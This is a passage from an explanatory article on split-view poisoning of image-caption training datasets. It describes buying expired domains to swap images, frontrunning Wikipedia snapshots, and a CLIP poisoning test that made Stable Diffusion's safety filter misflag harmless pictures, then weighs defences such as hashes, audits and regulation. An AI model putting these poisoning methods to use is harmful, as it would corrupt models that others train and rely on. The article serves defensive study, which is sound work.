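These shares are large enough for some attacks but probably not for changing a common word in an image generator. If 0.1 per cent of captions mention a dog, only about 40 of the 40,000 pictures would have one of those captions. Even someone who bought every expired domain in LAION-400M would control about 0.71 per cent of the dog pictures, if those domains hosted an average mix, while Shan and colleagues needed about 2 per cent even with optimised poison.

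An uncommon word is a better target for poisoning if most of its pictures come from a few websites. For example, a closed online shop may have hosted half the list's pictures of a product that few other sites sold. Whoever bought the shop's expired domain could replace half of the training examples for the product's name, even though those examples would make up a tiny part of the list.

### People kept downloading the lists

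Buying a domain affects only later downloads, so the attack works only if people are still downloading the images. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each list and recorded the requests that arrived over twelve months from August 2022. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other programs unrelated to the lists.

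They therefore counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of the list's links on their domains, including at least one link from each domain. At least half of that address's requests to their domains also had to be for links on the list.

By this strict count, people downloaded the original Conceptual Captions at least 29 times a month, LAION-400M at least 10 times and LAION-2B-en at least 7 times. Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, but they answered every image request with a "not found" error.

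The count probably understates how many people were exposed. Few users download a list of billions of links in full. Most choose a subset such as LAION-Aesthetics, and those users usually didn't request enough of the links to be counted.

### No evidence of abuse

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the list's release and now returned different pictures.

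"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for signs of poisoning in existing datasets. For Conceptual Captions, the original image files were available for comparison, and the search covered every domain with more than ten images. One domain fitted the pattern of a poisoning attack, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. For LAION-400M, a comparison of the original release with downloads from April and August 2022 found no suspicious domain.

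This is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought domains to poison these two lists by then. It is weaker evidence that nobody had swapped pictures in other ways, because the domain registration would not have changed if an attacker broke into a website or an owner replaced the pictures on their own site. The search also ended in 2022, before the paper drew attention to the method.

### The test with 1,000 replaced pictures

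Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether an attack could work with unchanged captions. They then trained a CLIP model on that copy, rather than a diffusion model.

The researchers chose ten target labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to pictures on cheap expired domains. Buying the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000. They replaced all 1,000 pictures for each label with copies of one unrelated picture. The attack succeeded if the trained model then gave that picture the target label, which happened for six of the ten labels, a success rate of 60 per cent.

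In a second set of replacements, Carlini and colleagues targeted the safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP to recognise sexual images. They chose ten harmless pictures and paired 1,000 copies of each with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. With the poisoned CLIP model, the filter wrongly flagged nine of the ten. An attacker could use this method to make a service block a particular harmless picture, such as a photograph of a politician.

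All twenty attacks were in the same training run, so the model trained on about 20,000 replaced pictures, or 0.005 per cent of the list.

The attack only had to change how CLIP classified one particular picture, so it doesn't show that replacing 1,000 pictures would make an image generator draw something else for "apple". The clearer risk is indirect, because a CLIP model trained on a poisoned list could pass its errors on to a generator that relies on it, even if the generator's own training pictures were clean.

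Removing duplicates before training would probably stop this version of the attack, which repeats one picture 1,000 times. But not every list has been deduplicated. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which builds a newer training set from LAION's links, cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. An attacker could also try to get around deduplication by using slightly different versions of the picture.

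### Edits timed to a snapshot

When a dataset is copied from a website that anyone can edit, an attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of its text twice a month, and developers train language models on it. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the page first, the false text stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning. The program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when it would reach each one, usually to within about 30 minutes. From records of past edits, they estimated that well-timed false edits could have entered the copy for 6.5 per cent of English articles and a median of 8.2 per cent across other languages. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate ignores protections such as blocking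 an attacker's internet address.

Wikipedia could defend itself by copying articles in random order, or by waiting before it publishes a copy and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the same records, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day.

Image collections can use the same defence. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) took 11.3 million candidate pictures for *Public Domain 12M* from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia. They waited two weeks after listing the pictures before downloading them, to give volunteers time to remove bad uploads. The wait works only against changes volunteers can notice, so it would probably not stop faint ones like Nightshade's.

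### What a cryptographic hash can detect

The main defence against swapped pictures is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 bits. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that gives the same one. The maintainer publishes the hash $h_i$ of each picture together with its link and caption. A developer who downloads a file $x_i'$ keeps it only if

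$$H(x_i')=h_i$$

where $H$ is the hash function. A cat in place of the dog fails the check, and so does the same dog with faintly altered pixels.

Harmless changes to a picture also make it fail the hash check. Websites often recompress or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the original Conceptual Captions from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Enforcing the check would have removed almost two thirds of the pictures still available.

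About 175 million of the pictures in LAION-400M, or 43 per cent, had also changed by April 2022, five months after the release that Carlini and colleagues used for comparison. The researchers had no original files to hash, so they counted a picture as changed if its CLIP similarity to the original was below 0.99. A hash check would probably have rejected more, because it also detects changes too small to affect CLIP. If an attacker had controlled 40,000 pictures, the hash check would have discarded more than 4,000 harmless pictures for each poisoned one.

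A perceptual hash avoids most of this loss. It encodes how a picture looks, so copies with different compression get the same or nearly the same code. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, much as pictures can be altered to mislead CLIP. Carlini and colleagues therefore don't consider perceptual hashes a meaningful defence against a deliberate swap.

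A developer could build a filter that combines several signals. If a file fails the cryptographic check but its CLIP embedding has barely changed and the domain has kept its owner, the change is probably harmless. Carlini and colleagues used similar signals to search for past attacks. The filter would keep many good pictures and still reject pictures from a recently purchased domain. It could miss pictures on a hacked website, but hacking a website is harder than paying $60 for expired domains.

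### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows only that an image has not changed since someone computed the hash, so a Nightshade image that was on the artist's website from the start would always pass the check.

A hash can only reveal changes made to an image after the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its current hashes presumably come from a later download. If someone had swapped a picture before that download, the poisoned version would pass the hash check and the original would fail it.

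LAION's hashes for its larger list use MD5, an older method with known weaknesses. Matching the MD5 hash of an existing file is still impractical, though, and the buyer of an expired domain would have to do this to swap in a poisoned image. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of an attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 instead, but it overstates what the known attacks can do in warning that an attacker might easily pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. Researchers can create two new files with the same MD5 hash, which would help someone who supplied the original picture. That person could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash, wait for the maintainer to list the harmless file, and then switch them.

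### Which lists and tools check hashes

Only two of the ten lists that Carlini and colleagues first examined had cryptographic hashes, and both were old collections of faces. Most people still didn't benefit from the hashes, because only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six more lists added hashes: both sizes of Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three datasets released after the first version of the Carlini paper still had none. CommonPool, a 2023 list of 12.8 billion links, has included hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, describes its SHA-256 column as a safeguard against data poisoning.

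The published hashes protect only people who check their downloads against them. The most popular download program, img2dataset, made 77 per cent of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the program that compares each file with its published hash, but it is off by default. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, version 1.47.0 computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every downloaded file without comparing it with anything. The comparison is suggested there for users who want to be "extra safe", with a warning that it also drops good pictures that websites have slightly changed.

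When Carlini and colleagues submitted their work to a security conference, reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, and so reveals no new kind of weakness. The researchers replied that the protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. This slightly exaggerates, since two of their ten lists had hashes, though both were small by current standards. They also argued that an attack matters if people rarely use the known defence. They believed LAION made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

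### Re-LAION-5B and newer downloads

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) says it had computed hashes of the original images in early 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues. Child protection organisations then supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION compared the two sets and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of the pictures.

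Re-LAION-5B still contains no images. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each entry as a link and a hash of the image file. LAION argues that comparing hashes keeps unknown pictures out of training sets built from the list. This protects only users who turn the comparison on, because the owner of an expired domain can serve any picture to everyone else.

The domains on newer lists are expiring too. By April 2026, Oh and colleagues had tried about 372 million links from DataComp's list. They downloaded images from 76 per cent of them. For another 2.9 per cent, or 10.9 million links, the download program couldn't find the domain name. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2022, because some lookups may have failed for temporary reasons and not every missing domain is for sale, but it suggests that the problem persists.

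Researchers who download images from old lists often check for failed downloads. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes testing whether each sampled link in the cleaned LAION list still responds. *Theia* (2026), which reconstructs a collection of disaster photographs from their original links, uses a download program that rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as images. These checks are useful, but they would accept an intact image with the wrong content.

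It is unclear how many commercial image generators still depend on LAION's links. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become reluctant to disclose their training data. A company that downloads the pictures again for each new model is exposed to swapped images every time, unless it reuses copies it saved in 2022, which later swaps can't affect.

### Storing the pictures

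Publishing the images with the captions, instead of links, would remove the problem. A large organisation could manage the storage. The developers of img2dataset downloaded LAION-5B in a week on ten machines, and the resized images took up 240 terabytes. Copyright and privacy are harder obstacles, because most owners never gave anyone permission to redistribute their pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of CommonPool, points out that a list of links requires every user to scrape the web again.

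Openly licensed pictures avoid the copyright problem. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) presents CommonCatalog, a collection of Creative Commons images, partly to address broken links and the poisoning they make possible. Meyer and colleagues went further and used only pictures that their sources had marked as public domain or released without restrictions. They collected 38 million from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature website iNaturalist. They then selected 12.4 million and stored them under their own control, so an expired domain can't affect anyone who downloads these copies.

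The resulting dataset is smaller and less varied. Public Domain 12M has about 0.2 per cent as many pairs as LAION-5B, and it contains too many old pictures and too many from Western countries. Storing a picture also doesn't remove any poison already in it. Museum collections are fairly safe from such poison because outsiders can't easily add pictures to them.

### Provenance records and audits by concept

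A provenance record states where a picture came from, when someone downloaded it and what has happened to it since. It makes repairs easier, though it doesn't prove that the picture is clean. If a developer learns that one domain served poisoned pictures in a certain month, the developer can use the records to find every picture from that domain and every model trained on them.

Public Domain 12M keeps a change history for each picture and lets anyone flag one for review. Flagged pictures disappear immediately, and a reviewer then restores them or replaces them with similar pictures from a reserve of about 25 million, to keep the dataset's overall make-up nearly the same. This system works best for problems that visitors can recognise, such as offensive or private pictures.

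Carlini and colleagues also suggest public logs of the links, captions and hashes in each dataset, modelled on the logs that web browsers use to detect false security certificates. With such a log, a maintainer who gave one customer a different list from everyone else would risk discovery. Hashes alone don't protect against a dishonest maintainer, who could supply false pictures with matching hashes.

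Totals for a whole list can also hide an attack on one word, which audits by concept can reveal. Suppose 6,000 captions in LAION-400M mention a certain product. If 0.71 per cent of their pictures were on expired domains, the rate for the whole list, there would be about 43. If an audit found that 600 came from domains registered after the list's release, a person should look at those pictures. Those 600 would be only 0.00015 per cent of the list, too few to stand out in any overall statistic.

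An audit can also use the CLIP embeddings that LAION saved to compare the new pictures for a word with the old ones. Harmless changes should leave most embeddings close to the saved ones. If the embeddings of hundreds of pictures for one word have all shifted towards the same different subject, someone may have replaced the pictures. This comparison can miss poison designed to mislead CLIP, so it works best with ownership records, which don't depend on what the pictures look like.

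### Government guidance

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), joint advice on protecting training data. It names LAION-2B and COYO-700M as examples of lists vulnerable to split-view poisoning. It also repeats the $60 estimate and concludes that attackers with few resources could carry out such an attack.

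Under the guidance, maintainers should publish a cryptographic hash for every item, download the items again periodically, and remove or flag any that have changed. They should also certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. Developers should check the hashes and discard every file that doesn't match. The guidance doesn't cover how much data they would lose this way, but the loss was almost two thirds in the test on Conceptual Captions.

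For data a developer already has, the agencies recommend a digitally signed record that lets people add entries but not change old ones. If someone permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version should get its own entry. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails. These measures protect against tampering inside the company, which the hashes on a public list can't do once the developer has changed the files.

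Raw web crawls have no trusted original version to hash. For these, the agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, an idea from Carlini and colleagues. An attacker would then need to control many sites instead of one. But the rule would exclude most personal photographs and much original art, which may appear on only one site, and it might leave little data on uncommon subjects. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

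The guidance is voluntary, and its authors accept that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data on this scale.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has binding rules on training data, but the relevant ones apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring, grading exams and border control, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't class an ordinary image generator for illustrations as high-risk.

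Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also have procedures that cover how they collected the data and where it came from. A developer who can't tell whether a domain changed hands before the download would find it hard to show that data from a list of links meets these requirements.

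Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and explicitly mentions data poisoning. Where appropriate, a high-risk system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate its training data or the pretrained components it uses. The rule on pretrained components matters for a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's CLIP model, since that model may have been trained on a poisoned list. Neither article requires hashes or any other specific technique.

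Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. If the postponement holds, no developer has to comply with either article yet.
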